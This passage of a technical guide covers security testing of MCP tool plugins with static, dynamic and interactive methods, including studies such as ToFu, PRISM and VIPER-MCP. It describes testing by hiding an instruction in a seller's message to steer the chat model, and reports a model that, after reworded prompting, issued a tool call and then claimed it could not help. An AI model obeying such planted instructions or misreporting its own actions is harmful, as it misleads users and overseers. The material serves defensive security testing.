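One of the confirmed servers is a text editor with a tool for viewing files. If the tool receives the path of a folder, its handler inserts the path into a shell command that lists the folder's contents. The handler checks only that the path is absolute, meaning that it starts from the top of the file system. This check addresses a different kind of flaw and doesn't prevent command injection, because an absolute path can still contain characters with a special meaning to the shell.

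Another server retrieves security reports from a public website and passes part of the website's reply to `eval`, a function that runs text as code. The caller supplies only the report's name. The dangerous text comes from the website, so a rule that treats only tool arguments as sources could miss this path, as it would miss the one from the seller's stored invoice address.

None of the 118 paths is a file-path flaw, although such flaws made up ten of the 32 benchmark cases. One possible reason is that many plugins are meant to read and write files, and their code may not show which folders the owner wanted to protect. Whatever the reason, a clean scan is weaker evidence that `save_report` is safe than that a shell command is safe.

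Hou and colleagues also switched off parts of MCP-BiFlow to see what each contributed. They used 859 individually reviewed results, which they counted differently from the 118 paths.

| Version | Results | Confirmed | Unresolved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 859 | 424 | 302 | 133 |
| Without recognition of MCP entry points | 636 | 287 | 251 | 98 |
| Without the language model's judgment of sources | 621 | 324 | 210 | 87 |
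| Without the language model's judgment of guards | 859 | 424 | 368 | 67 |

Without entry-point recognition, the analyser missed 137 confirmed flaws, nearly a third of the total. Having the language model judge guards revealed no additional flaws but resolved 66 doubtful cases, which saved reviewers work.

### Why estimates of insecure servers differ

The 87 servers with confirmed flaws are 0.6% of the repositories in that study. In *MCP-in-SoS*, Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) analysed 222 Python MCP servers, each with more than 100 GitHub stars (a sign of popularity), and found at least one weakness in 191 of them, or 86%.

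Hou and colleagues counted a few kinds of flaw that people had confirmed, while Kumar and colleagues counted the output of several tools across 51 types of weakness. Kumar and colleagues ran CodeQL, another analyser called Joern, and, on some servers, a scanner from Cisco. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 draft 54 queries for Joern, then refined the queries until they ran without errors and behaved consistently. Such queries can still flag harmless code, and the paper gives no precision figure for the findings.

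The tools produced 15,962 findings, an average of about 84 for each server that had any. Missing authorization accounted for 30.4%, exposure of sensitive information for 15.9% and missing authentication for 15.3%. SQL injection accounted for 6.7%. Many of the access-control findings may describe the code correctly without being flaws. For example, a plugin that runs on one person's laptop and accepts calls only from that person's chat program may not need its own login.

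A query can find handlers that contain no recognisable permission check, but it would have difficulty telling `refund` from a handler that needs no check, or recognising that `own_order` performs one. The high share of missing authorization therefore may not mean that a scanner would catch `refund`.

Kumar and colleagues also rate 47.6% of the 191 servers as high risk and 18.3% as very high. They scored the servers using general ratings for each type of weakness and scaled the scores from the lowest server to the highest. "High" therefore describes a server's position within this group, and a set of much safer servers could produce a similar spread. The study supports the modest claim that scanners usually find something to investigate in a popular Python server. The share of servers that an attacker could exploit probably lies between the two figures, since MCP-BiFlow misses flaws and its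 makers reviewed only the highest-risk results.

### Following data through a model call

Some plugins call a language model themselves, for example to turn a customer's question into search conditions. The code inserts the question into a prompt and sends it to the model, but nothing in the program shows how the model's answer depends on the question. In *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) note that CodeQL and Semgrep don't treat the answer as a source, so they lose track of any data that passes through the model.

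The PRISM system links the values inserted into a prompt to the model's output by comparing the two. It uses 25 labels to describe what the model did with each value, such as copying, translating or summarising it, turning it into program code, or reducing it to a yes or no. Three language models from different companies assign the labels independently and then discuss any disagreements. PRISM keeps each label that at least two of them choose.

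Four labels mean that the value had no effect on the answer: the model ignored it, lacked the context to use it, lacked the ability, or refused on policy grounds. If N is the set of these four labels and L(p) is the set of labels for an inserted value p, then PRISM's rule is

p reaches the answer if and only if L(p) ⊄ N.

The value counts as passing through if at least one label is outside the four. In that case, a language model analyzes the surrounding code to determine whether the answer can reach a particular sink.

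Xu and colleagues tested PRISM on 353 pairs from 62 Python files, each consisting of an inserted value and a sink. Human reviewers judged that an attacker's text could travel from the value to the sink in 110 of the pairs. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Method | Real paths found, out of 110 | False alarms, out of 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Treat every answer from a model as untrusted | 110 | 243 |
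| Ask GPT-5.5 about the whole path at once | 43 | 19 |
| Ask DeepSeek-v4 about the whole path at once | 75 | 54 |
| PRISM, with GPT-5.5 reading the code | 103 | 39 |

Compared with distrusting everything, PRISM raises 204 fewer false alarms but misses seven more real paths. The paper's discussion of errors counts 17 of each kind, which doesn't match its own percentages. The labels probably account for only a small part of the reduction in false alarms, because only 7% of inserted values in the full collection of 8,119 examples had no effect on the answer. Most of the improvement must then come from the step that analyzes the code, whose task is easier when it doesn't have to infer what the model did with the value.

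The labels also have a weakness as security evidence, because they describe how a model handled one plausible value. An attacker would look for a value that the model does not ignore. Even in this test, four of the 30 pairs labeled "Ignored" carried an attacker's text to the sink.

The same problem affects PRISM's best result. PRISM flagged six known flaws in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and cleared all six repaired versions. It cleared them because the model ignored or refused the injected text. The result might differ with another model or a better attack.

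A plugin's builder can usually avoid the question by marking the output of any model call inside the plugin as a source, just like a tool argument. PRISM is more useful for sorting alarms in a large application, where a team has to decide which of many to investigate first.

### Language models as static testers

A language model can also look for flaws in code without anyone having to write rules. In *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?*, Yohn, Flancher and colleagues (2026) tested this in June with three models small enough for a gaming laptop: gemma3, llama3.1 and qwen2.5. Their agent gave the model one Python file at a time, with a prompt to list any security problems. They ran it on the habit tracker Beaverhabits, the security service Fail2ban and the package manager Yum, about 100,000 lines in all.

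The models missed most of the 41 problems of medium or high severity that Bandit had reported, four in Beaverhabits and 37 in Fail2ban. Each model had a recall of 0.25 on Beaverhabits, equivalent to finding one of the four, and none exceeded 0.03 on Fail2ban. Of the reports that the researchers checked as possible false alarms, 14% to 89% were false, depending on the model and project. The models often gave line numbers or files that did not exist. A scan took the models one to four hours, compared with less than a minute for Bandit.

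These scores measure agreement with Bandit more than the ability to find flaws. Yohn and colleagues treated Bandit's findings as correct, so a model lost credit for ignoring a harmless line that Bandit had flagged and gained none for finding a real flaw that Bandit had missed. The models did suggest several possible flaws that Bandit had not flagged, but nobody confirmed them. The agent also used one fixed prompt and showed the model each file in isolation, so the model could not have followed `name` into a helper in another file.

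Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 date from 2024 and Gemma 3 from early 2025. The experiment's results should caution a developer who plans to run one of these models on a laptop, but they are a poor guide to stronger models. The PRISM study tested several stronger models on a different task. When asked about a whole path at once, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek-v4 and Qwen-3.7+ found between 39% and 68% of the real paths. When PRISM had already determined what happened inside the model call, they found between 88% and 94%. The study did not test the strongest models of late 2026, which may also do better when asked about a whole path.

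For now, a model is a sensible addition to rules that have passed their own tests, especially for judging whether a particular guard stops a certain kind of value. MCP-BiFlow uses a model in much this way. The team should require an exact line number and a harmless test input with every flaw the model reports. It can then spot invented line numbers and run the input on a private copy of the plugin, which can show whether the flaw is real.

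## Dynamic testing: finding flaws by calling the running plugin

Testers can run a private copy of the order desk to answer questions that its code leaves open. Dynamic testing (DAST) examines a running plugin from outside. It needs no source code, so a company can use it on a plugin it has bought. It also covers the settings, library versions and database permissions that the plugin runs with. However, a dynamic test finds flaws only in code that its calls reach, and the plugin needs working versions of all the services it depends on.

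### From an isolated copy to a verdict

The tester starts with an isolated copy and invented data. For the order desk, this means a small database of test customers, an empty reports folder and a simulated payment service that records requests without moving money. The copy should have its own passwords and no route to the marketplace's real systems.

Isolation is necessary because test calls have real effects. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that tests MCP servers automatically. Four of the servers interfered with the machine running the tests. One deleted files outside its working folder, one followed a path out of its permitted folder, one closed terminal sessions it had not opened, and one kept starting new processes. The researchers limited the damage by running each test in an isolated environment, or sandbox.

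Next, the tester requests the list of tools and compares it with the parameter inventory. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* explains that a server may hide a tool from some users without stopping them from calling it. So the tester should call any tool missing from the list by name, using an account that isn't supposed to have it.

The tester then needs three kinds of input. Ordinary values show that the tool works. Values that break the schema, such as 91 for `days_back` or an undeclared field, show whether the server enforces its limits. The third kind fits the schema but could still do harm, such as a well-formed URL that leads to a private address. A fuzzer is a program that generates many such inputs, often by making small changes to earlier ones. Random text would mostly fail validation, so a fuzzer for plugins works better if it starts from a valid call and changes one or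 two arguments.

Finally, the tester makes the calls and applies an oracle, the rule that decides whether a run has shown a flaw:

```text
start an isolated copy of the plugin with test data
for each tool in the inventory:
    confirm that an ordinary call succeeds
    for each parameter and each test value:
        restore the test data
        call the tool with that value, and ordinary values elsewhere
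        record the reply, the delay, and any change to files, data or network
        report a flaw if the record breaks the oracle's rule
```

Testers can easily skip the ordinary call, but without it a refused attack is little evidence that a tool is secure. Ananto and colleagues ran all 123 tools of a server for Sitecore, a system for managing websites, and only one succeeded because the others failed at login. A tester who counted those failures as rejected attacks would have given the server an excellent score that the results didn't support.

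Existing scanners can do much of this testing. ZAP (2026), the project behind a free scanner for web applications, added support for MCP in May. The scanner lists a server's tools, sends each a sample request with plausible values, and then attacks the arguments using its general rules for web applications. It had no MCP-specific rules at that point. ZAP warns that an active scan sends calls that change data, and recommends a test deployment for tools with real side effects. The scan begins with the `initialize` message, which MCP dropped in July, so anyone scanning a newer server should check that the scan found every tool.

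### Four signals and how they mislead

A tester outside the program has to infer what happened inside it. Four signals are especially useful:

| Signal | What it may show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| An error | The database tried to interpret part of the argument as SQL | The handler may have rejected the value properly but worded the error badly. A server that hides all errors gives no signal. |
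| A changed result | The argument altered a query's logic | A broader search term also returns more records. A limit on the number of results can hide the extra ones. |
| A delay | An injected command paused the program, or the server tried to reach an address | The network may be slow, or the server may have just started. A plugin that works in the background replies at once either way. |
| A request at the tester's own server | The plugin contacted an address from the argument | Fetching pages may be the tool's purpose. A firewall may block requests to the tester but allow internal ones. |

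A control call makes each signal more reliable. To test for SQL injection, for example, the tester can send two inputs that differ only in whether an added condition is true or false. If the results differ in the expected way every time, the database is probably evaluating the condition. When testing for delays, the tester should alternate test and control calls, because a single slow reply could be a coincidence. When testing for outgoing requests, the tester can use a different web address in each call to see which call caused which request.

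Some flaws produce none of these signals. For example, when a file name leads outside the permitted folder, the tool may write the file and return its usual message. The tester then has to inspect the disk, which is easy on a private copy but usually impossible on someone else's server.

### Testing the order desk

Suppose the test database contains two customers. Anna owns order 1001, Ben owns order 1002, and the tester signs in as Ben.

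In the original `find_orders`, a stray quotation mark in `filter` causes a database error, which is a useful clue. The test data also allow a stricter oracle, which requires every returned order to belong to Ben. If a filter's logic cancels the customer limit, the plugin returns Anna's order and fails the test. This oracle works even if the server hides its errors, whatever the size of the reply.

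For `save_report`, the tester supplies a file name that leads to a neighbouring folder and compares the file system before and after the call. Any new file outside the reports folder is a violation. The tester should repeat the comparison with the name of an existing file, because overwriting a file doesn't change the list of file names.

The original version of `fetch_invoice` is meant to fetch pages from sellers' websites, so a request to a public test server doesn't prove a flaw. The tester should instead place a server on the copy's private network and give it an ordinary-looking domain name. A second test uses a public page that redirects to the private server. If either request reaches that server, the address check has failed. The repaired version takes an order number instead of a URL, so the tester has to store the hostile address in a test seller's invoice record and then request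 that invoice.

A general scanner is unlikely to catch `refund`. The original handler accepts Anna's order number from Ben, makes the refund and returns a normal reply, with no error or unusual delay. OWASP's *Testing for Insecure Direct Object References (OTG-AUTHZ-004)* describes the appropriate test, which uses at least two accounts that own different objects:

```python
def test_refund_checks_the_owner():
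    ben = sign_in("ben", approve_confirmations=True)

    assert call(ben, "refund", order_id=1002, amount=500).ok       # Ben's order
    payments.clear()

    assert call(ben, "refund", order_id=1001, amount=500).refused  # Anna's order
    assert payments.requests == []
```

The first call shows that refunds work. The test approves every confirmation automatically, so a missing approval can't cause the refusal. The last line checks the simulated payment service because a faulty handler could send the payment and then report an error. The original `refund` fails this test and the repaired one passes.

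The team also needs a test in which Ben requests a refund on his own order but nobody approves it. The payment service should again receive nothing.

### Calling a tool directly or through a model

All the tests so far send arguments straight to the plugin. A tester can also work through the chat application, for example by hiding an instruction in a seller's message and then asking an ordinary question about the order. *MCP in Burp Suite* (Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes how the security company TrustedSec regularly tests MCP tools this way. When a client whose MCP server had to be publicly accessible asked for a direct assessment, Kirkpatrick built an extension for Burp Suite, a popular program for manual testing. The extension prepares a sample request for each tool.

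Calling the plugin directly tests its own code. The tester chooses the exact arguments, can send hundreds of them quickly and can rerun a failed test after a repair. This can reveal a flaw that the rest of the application currently keeps attackers from reaching. Prompting the model tests whether an attacker could reach the flaw through the application, including any filters and confirmation steps, but it can miss a flaw if the model happens to generate a harmless value.

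Ananto and colleagues observed such a miss when they compared their system, ToFu, with the one in *VIPER-MCP* (2026). VIPER-MCP looks for dangerous paths in a server's code and then has an agent write prompts to trigger them. Its code analysis identified a possible SSRF flaw in a server for the content system Directus, but the agent called the tool with a public example address and did not confirm the flaw. ToFu sent hostile addresses directly and reported it.

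VIPER-MCP's code analysis flagged 48 of 273 servers, and its agent confirmed an exploit in 11. ToFu also flagged seven of those 11. The other four had tools meant to run code or commands from the caller, and VIPER-MCP counted their use as an exploit. Whether that is fair depends on the deployment, because a tool that runs scripts as designed may still be too dangerous for an assistant that processes strangers' messages.

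In a prompt-based test, the oracle should examine the calls and their effects, because the model's final answer can be misleading. Ananto and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 two harmless dummy tools with alarming names. The model refused at first, but after a change of wording it issued a call with exactly the arguments the tester had supplied. The application ran the call, and the model then wrote that it could not help. A tester who looked only at that answer would have recorded a refusal. The test framework in *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) avoids this problem by recording the protocol messages and checking the resulting behaviour with objective rules.

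Results also vary between runs. A model usually picks each token partly at random, and Ananto and colleagues found that VIPER-MCP's agent made different choices even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove this randomness. One failed attempt therefore says little. If a prompt triggers the call with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

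1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a prompt works 20% of the time, the chance that it triggers a call at least once in 14 runs is 1 − 0.8¹⁴ ≈ 95.6%. If it works only 1% of the time, that chance falls to 13%, and reaching 95% takes 299 runs. After 14 runs without a call, success rates up to about 19% remain plausible at the usual 95% confidence level.

Each run needs a fresh conversation with empty memory and restored data, because an early refusal could otherwise affect later runs. The calculation applies only to the prompt, model and tools tested. An attacker who can try different wordings may succeed more often than any fixed prompt, and a new model version makes the old measurements obsolete. A plugin builder should therefore fix a flaw that direct calls reveal, even if no prompt has triggered it yet.

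### ToFu: turning descriptions into tests

A tester can write an oracle for four tools by hand, but thousands of unfamiliar tools require automation. A schema may describe both a URL and a file name as text, so a fuzzer can't use it to determine which dangers to test for. ToFu gets that information from the tool's description, which the developer wrote to help models use the tool. Ananto and colleagues treat the description as a promise about how the tool handles its inputs.

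ToFu has 74 checks, which the paper calls sanitizers. Each check specifies the kind of argument it applies to, a set of hostile inputs, a rule that should hold and the evidence needed to judge it. For example, the check for path traversal applies to file names and paths, supplies values that point outside the tool's permitted folder, and requires the tool to stay inside it.

For each tool, GPT-4.1 receives the name, description and schema, and selects the relevant checks. It also specifies how the tool should respond to a forbidden value, by refusing it, returning a harmless default such as an empty list, or accepting it because that is the tool's purpose. The model then writes about 11 starting inputs. It has no further role, and fixed rules judge the results. The main rule for judging from outside is

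V(x) ∧ ¬Reject(T(x), E),

where V(x) means that a check forbids input x, T(x) is the tool's response, and E is any evidence of side effects. ToFu reports a violation if the check forbids the value and the tool does not reject it. In Python servers, ToFu can also record operations inside the program, which is a form of interactive testing.

One tool in the study takes screenshots of web pages. The description of its only required parameter is "The URL of the webpage to screenshot", and the server checks that the value is a well-formed URL. ToFu supplied a URL that pointed to a file on the server's disk, and the tool returned a picture of the file. The schema allowed the value and nothing crashed, but the result violated the description, which specifies a webpage. The researchers repeated the call by hand and confirmed that the tool could display any file its user account could read.

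### What ToFu found in 273 servers

Ananto and colleagues started with a catalogue of 13,875 MCP records. After they removed duplicates, unpopular projects and other unsuitable entries, 1,404 repositories in Python or JavaScript offered at least one tool. The team got successful replies from only 273 of them, which had 3,405 tools in total. Missing credentials, missing services and crashes at startup ruled out many of the rest.

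ToFu tested each reachable tool for 60 seconds and also ran for 24 hours on 34 servers. It reported 508 candidate flaws. The researchers reproduced the findings and considered what each server was meant to do. They rejected 103 candidates and merged 152 duplicates, which left 253 vulnerabilities affecting 343 tools in 118 servers.

| Vulnerability | Number |
|---|---|
| Reflected output: the tool returns part of its input without making special characters safe | 115 |
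| Path traversal | 64 |
| Log injection: line breaks in an argument can create false log entries | 58 |
| SSRF | 7 |
| Data exfiltration: the tool reads a sensitive file and sends it out in the same call | 5 |
| Command injection | 3 |
| Temporary file left behind | 1 |

Of the 273 servers, 43% are affected, but the 253 vulnerabilities differ greatly in severity. Reflected output and log injection make up 68% of the vulnerabilities. Reflected output can let an attacker run a script if a browser displays the reply as a web page, but may do little if the application shows it as plain text. The paper rates log injection as low-impact when the text reaches only a debugging log. Path traversal, SSRF and command injection together account for 74 cases, or 29%, and deserve attention first.

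ToFu's findings also depend on how a tool is described. If the developer of the screenshot tool changed "webpage" to "any address", the tool would match its description but be just as dangerous. ToFu has little to test when a description is vague. None of ToFu's 74 checks compares an order's owner with the signed-in customer, so the original `refund` would probably pass.

The sample contains only servers that worked without missing credentials or services, so the 43% is not an estimate for all MCP servers. The 3,062 tools outside the 343 affected ones are not necessarily safe. In each of three later runs, ToFu executed only about 1,500 of the 3,405 tools.

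Chance also affected the results of those three runs, which produced 436, 428 and 427 candidates, with only 342 appearing in all three. Longer tests can also find more flaws. Of the 253 confirmed vulnerabilities, 22 appeared only in the 24-hour runs, after 111 seconds to 70 minutes of testing a tool. Only 34 servers had such a run, so the others may well contain more.

When the researchers ran every check on every tool, instead of only the checks GPT-4.1 selected, they found 13 real flaws that ToFu had missed, five of them SSRF flaws in one WordPress server. But the number of reports more than doubled, and over 90% of those on newly flagged tools were false. A team testing a single plugin could review the extra reports, but doing so for hundreds of servers would be impractical.

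Ananto and colleagues also ran five other analysers on the same servers. Together, they flagged 88 servers that ToFu did not, while ToFu alone flagged eight. CodeQL flagged 95 servers, 56 of which ToFu also flagged. In about 63% of the 88 servers that ToFu did not flag, it never reached the tool's main code because the server failed to start, hung or rejected every input. Some of the remaining findings concerned settings or rare timing problems that a single call is unlikely to reveal.

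Counts of flagged servers can also mislead. Schipper (2026), in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, describes a July study, *Rethinking MCP Security*, in which existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky. The study concluded that these signals were unreliable. ToFu's reports each included a specific input that reviewers could rerun, which let them reject a fifth of the reports.

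### Testing servers on the public internet

ToFu ran its servers in a laboratory, but Padilla tested live ones in the July 2026 assessment that confirmed 640 production MCP servers. A program called Corvus ran tests on 414 of them, and Padilla manually reviewed the stronger findings. This process found 68 reportable vulnerabilities, including SQL injection, SSRF and path traversal. Padilla filed a security advisory for each, and 19 of the advisories were public at the time of writing.

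The most widely applicable result is that 380 of the 414 servers (91.8%) did not use OAuth. Some of these used API keys or fixed access tokens instead, so not all 380 were open to anyone. The paper blurs this distinction when it later calls the 91.8% "unauthenticated". The third round of measurement gives a better indication of open access, because 106 of 464 confirmed servers (23%) offered tools that required no credentials.

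Padilla's evidence for individual flaws shows how much a tester has to infer from outside. One server's `fetch_url` tool accepted any address, and Padilla gave it the internal address where machines in Amazon's cloud get their credentials. The reply took 11.9 seconds, against 0.3 seconds for a baseline call. Padilla concluded from the delay that the server could reach the credential service.

The delay suggests that the server tried to connect, but it doesn't show that the service answered, because a failed connection can also take several seconds to time out. The paper describes the baseline as calls to unreachable addresses in one place and as harmless requests in another, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The maintainer later restricted the tool to approved websites, which was a sensible fix whether or not the credentials were reachable.

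The evidence for the SQL injection flaw is that an input designed to make a search condition always true produced a much larger reply than the baseline, and that the maintainer released a patch. Padilla did not read or keep any of the returned documents, which was appropriate on somebody else's server but left weaker evidence. On a private copy, Padilla could have filled the database with marked records and checked exactly which ones came back.

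Padilla alone built the scanner, reviewed its findings and decided which ones to report. He acknowledges the risk of confirmation bias but gives no measured precision or recall for the scanner's modules. The modules' raw counts, such as 38 servers with command injection and 29 with SSRF, are therefore less reliable than the 68 reviewed findings. The reviewed findings also need independent replication, which is difficult because many of the servers disappear within days.

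The study also raises a question of permission. Padilla limited the number of simultaneous connections, left out tests that could overload a server, and reported flaws to maintainers before naming the servers publicly. But the paper doesn't describe asking owners for permission before testing. The lack of a login doesn't amount to consent, and unauthorised testing can be illegal in many countries. Testing can also cause harm that the tester didn't foresee, as when servers in ToFu's laboratory deleted files and closed sessions. A company that wants to test a supplier's remote plugin should get written permission that names the systems and the kinds of test, or ask the supplier for a separate test copy.

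## Interactive testing: watching the code while it runs

Padilla had to infer from an 11.9-second delay that a server had tried to reach an internal address. A hook inside that server could have recorded the address and the line of code that requested it. Interactive testing (IAST) adds such hooks to a running program, then relies on ordinary tests or use to run the code. Vendors call the added software an agent, but it is unrelated to AI agents, and "monitor" describes it better.

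### One harmless call to `save_report`

A monitor loads with the program and changes how three kinds of operation work. It marks outside data as untrusted when the data enters. When the program joins, cuts or replaces text, the monitor copies any marks to the result. It also checks whether each value that reaches a sink has marks.

Datadog sells software for monitoring applications, and its *IAST Development Guide* explains how interactive testing works in its Python product. The monitor rewrites the program's code as Python imports it, and wraps sensitive functions such as those that open files or run commands. It also marks untrusted text, recording where each stretch starts, how long it is and where it came from.

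Suppose Ben asks for a report on his own order, and the model supplies the name `order-1002`. With a monitor that treats tool arguments as untrusted, the original `save_report` would produce these events:

1. The call arrives, and the monitor marks all ten characters of `name`.
2. The handler joins the name to the folder path. The result is `/srv/reports/order-1002`, and the monitor records that its last ten characters are untrusted.
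3. The handler passes the path to `write_file`, which calls `open`. The wrapper around `open` finds the marked characters and no sign that a guard has approved them.
4. The monitor reports a possible path traversal, with the argument's name, the path and the line that called `open`. It then lets `open` run, and the plugin saves Ben's report as usual.

The finding is correct even though the file name was harmless and nothing went wrong, because the same code would also pass on a name that leads out of the folder. Contrast Security, another company that sells such monitors, explains in *How it DOESN'T work* that its products check whether a user controls a file name or query, not whether the input contains suspicious characters. A tester therefore doesn't have to guess which hostile value would work, or search the disk for damage afterwards.

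### What a monitor can confirm

Datadog's *Runtime Code Analysis (IAST)* says that the product reports a flaw only after confirming that untrusted input reached a vulnerable point. This doesn't confirm that an attacker could do harm. For example, the repaired `save_report` still builds its path from `name`, so a monitor that doesn't recognise the folder check could report it as a flaw.

Datadog lets a team register its own guards, which are functions that check or clean a value. After a value passes through one, the monitor adds a "secure mark" that applies only to particular types of flaw, so the monitor can still flag a value guarded against path traversal when it's used in a shell command. The check in the repaired handler is an `if` statement, so the team would have to move it into a function before registering it.

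Registering a guard hides findings, so a team should test the guard first. For example, the developer of fetch-mcp might reasonably have registered `is_ip_private` as a guard against SSRF. The monitor would then have stopped reporting the flaw, even though that function never refused a complete URL.

The repaired `find_orders` needs no registered guard, because the text of its query contains no marked characters.

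### Dynamic testing and runtime protection

Dynamic and interactive tests can use the same calls to a plugin. A dynamic test checks the plugin's replies and side effects, so it usually needs a hostile value to cause a visible failure, while an interactive test checks what happens inside the plugin. Interactive testing requires a monitor installed alongside the plugin. A company can install one for a plugin it runs itself, but not for a supplier's remote service.

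Runtime protection uses similar hooks to block attacks in production. Contrast Security's testing product, Assess, and its protection product, Protect, share a single agent, according to the company's *How Contrast works*. The 2021 paper *Deriving Static Security Testing from Runtime Security Protection for Web Applications* describes protection built on taint analysis, in which a parallel "shadow" execution tracks the security level of each value.

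Testing and protection need different rules. A test can report every untrusted file name that reaches `open`, but a protection system that blocked them all would stop `save_report` from working. The protection system has to allow `order-1002` and block a name that leads elsewhere.

| Call to the original order desk | Dynamic test | Interactive test | Runtime protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| `save_report` with a harmless name | No sign of a flaw | Reports the flaw | Allows the call |
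| `save_report` with a name that leads out of the folder | Finds the flaw if the tester inspects the disk | Reports the flaw | Should block the write |
| `refund` on another customer's order | Finds the flaw if the test compares owners | Reports nothing | Allows the refund |

Runtime protection can reduce the danger from a known flaw while a team waits for a repair. It doesn't remove the flaw, and it can block real customers by mistake. Buyers should check what the protection covers and whether it is turned on. Datadog's *Releases* describes Python protection for file access and outgoing requests, which is off by default.

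The two vendors disagree about where to run interactive testing. Contrast Security says customers should not run Assess in production, because it gathers a lot of detail for developers. Datadog designed its product to use legitimate traffic, and the product lowers a finding's severity if the affected service is not in production. For the order desk, the isolated copy used for dynamic testing is the safer place to start.

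### How a model call erases the marks

Suppose a seller's message suggests a file name, and a monitor in the chat application marks the message as untrusted. The application inserts the message into a prompt and sends it to the model over the network. The reply arrives as new, unmarked text, even if the model has copied the seller's file name exactly.

The marks would not reach the plugin in any case, because they exist in one program's memory and the plugin usually runs as a separate program. The plugin's monitor therefore has to mark every tool argument as the call arrives, regardless of who first supplied the value.

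Whether a commercial monitor does this may depend on how the call arrives. Datadog's guide lists web requests, including their parameters, headers and bodies, as the source of untrusted data. A remote MCP server receives its tool arguments in the body of a web request, so the monitor may mark them without special treatment. Many local MCP servers instead receive calls without a web request, through standard input, the channel a program uses to read typed text. Vendors add sources one protocol at a time. For example, Datadog's release notes list support for messages in gRPC, a system for calls between programs, as a separate feature.

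Datadog's *Python Compatibility Requirements* lists three supported web frameworks (Django, FastAPI and Flask) and no MCP framework. The product may still work on MCP servers, but the team would need to try it to find out. As with a static analyser, they can test the monitor on the original `save_report`, here by making one harmless call in a test copy.

If a plugin calls a language model itself, the monitor should mark the reply in the same way. If there are too many such calls to review at once, results from Xu and colleagues suggest starting with those where the model turns an inserted value into program code. In their test, an attacker's text could reach a dangerous operation in 52 of the 61 pairs where the model had done this, and in none of the 11 where it had written a general summary.

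### A small hook for one kind of sink

A team whose monitor can't mark tool arguments can build a narrow substitute. The test below runs the plugin in the same process, passes a distinctive but harmless name, and records any call to `open` whose path contains that name.

```python
def test_where_the_name_goes(monkeypatch):
    seen, real_open = [], open

    def watched_open(file, *args, **kwargs):
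        if "marker-7351" in str(file):
            seen.append((file, traceback.extract_stack()[-2]))  # path, calling line
        return real_open(file, *args, **kwargs)

    monkeypatch.setattr("builtins.open", watched_open)
    assert call(ben, "save_report", order_id=1002, name="marker-7351").ok
    print(seen)
```

For the original plugin, the test prints the path and the line in `write_file` that opened it. A reviewer then has to check whether a guard checks the path before that line runs. The hook loses track of a name that the handler encodes or shortens, and it misses files that the program opens in other ways, such as with the `open` method of a Python `Path` object. Complete coverage takes far more work. *VIPER-MCP* lists 133 Python functions as possible sinks for path traversal alone.

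Testers can also use planted values to check what a plugin sends back to the model, which Datadog's list of flaw types doesn't cover. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents SandScope, which puts distinctive values into a server's environment variables, files and tool arguments. It then calls tools that look harmless and searches their results for those values. SandScope works without hooks in the server's code.

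SandScope tried to run 91 popular repositories and succeeded with 35. In a closer examination, it reran 33 of these and found planted values in the output of 12. One server returned a planted environment variable, which in normal use might have held a password. Another only repeated an invalid repository name in an error message, so a match is not necessarily a flaw. Tan and colleagues also warn that finding no match proves little, because SandScope can't recognise a value that the server has encrypted, compressed or summarised.

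### Code that the tests never reach

Like a dynamic test, a monitor covers only code that runs, and calling a tool may not run all of its code. If every test of `save_report` names another customer's order, `own_order` rejects the call before the handler opens a file, so the monitor reports nothing. The tests for each tool need to include successful calls that exercise its different branches.

Coverage figures designed for websites can hide such gaps. Contrast Security bases its findings on "exercised routes", and its route coverage links each vulnerability to the web request that triggered it. An MCP server usually receives every tool call at one web address. A measure that counts addresses could therefore show full coverage when the team has tested only `find_orders`, so the team should count tools and branches instead.

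Sampling can create another gap. To save time, Datadog's Python monitor analyses 30% of requests by default. If it picks requests independently at random, and a test suite calls each of the four order desk tools once, the chance that it analyses all four calls is

0.3⁴ = 0.0081,

or about 0.8%. A single tool would need nine calls for a 95% chance of at least one analysis, since 1 − 0.7⁹ ≈ 96%. In a test environment, the team should turn the sampling rate up to 100%.

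Datadog closes a finding if the monitor doesn't detect the flaw again within 14 days. After a new version is released, it does so once the flaw has gone undetected in that version for 24 hours. If nobody calls a rarely used tool such as `save_report` during that time, its finding can close although the code is unchanged. Repeating the test that revealed the flaw gives better evidence of a repair than a closed finding does.

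### Language support and overhead

Support varies greatly by language. Of the 35 flaw types in Datadog's table, the product covers 31 for Java, 20 for Node.js (which runs JavaScript on servers) and 11 for Python, where it is still in preview. Most MCP servers use the languages with less coverage. *VIPER-MCP* puts Python, JavaScript and TypeScript at 83.7% of the ecosystem. However, the product covers SQL injection, command injection, path traversal and SSRF for every language in the table.

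The documents conflict on whether the Python monitor detects code injection in tools that run code. The public table lists this detection as unsupported, but the development guide lists it as supported. A team that depends on this check should try it on a handler with a known flaw.

Following data through every operation also slows a program down, because full tracking in Java adds a second variable for each one in the program and instructions to update it. In *Dynamic Taint Tracking using Partial Instrumentation for Java Applications*, Thakur (2024) reduced this slowdown by using static analysis to find the methods that could lie between chosen sources and sinks, and tracking data only there. Some standard benchmark programs ran significantly faster as a result. But the monitor would lose the marks in any relevant method that the static analysis overlooked.

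A monitor can also make a program unstable. According to the release notes *pypi ddtrace 4.0.1*, Datadog fixed a memory error that crashed MCP servers running several worker processes. A team should run its ordinary tests with and without the monitor to tell a fault in the plugin from one in the monitor.

### Finding the flaw in `refund`

Like a static analyser, a monitor misses the flaw in the original `refund` because the flaw is a missing ownership check, which doesn't create an unsafe flow of text.

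In the test copy, a team can automate this comparison with a wrapper around `payments.refund` that looks up the order's owner and raises an error if that person isn't the signed-in customer. The wrapper applies to every tool that issues refunds, including any that developers add later.

A harmless call was enough to expose the flaw in `save_report`, but exposing the one in `refund` still takes the earlier test in which Ben requests a refund on Anna's order. When Ben refunds his own order, the owner matches and the wrapper finds nothing wrong.

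### VIPER-MCP: static paths, runtime hooks and revised prompts

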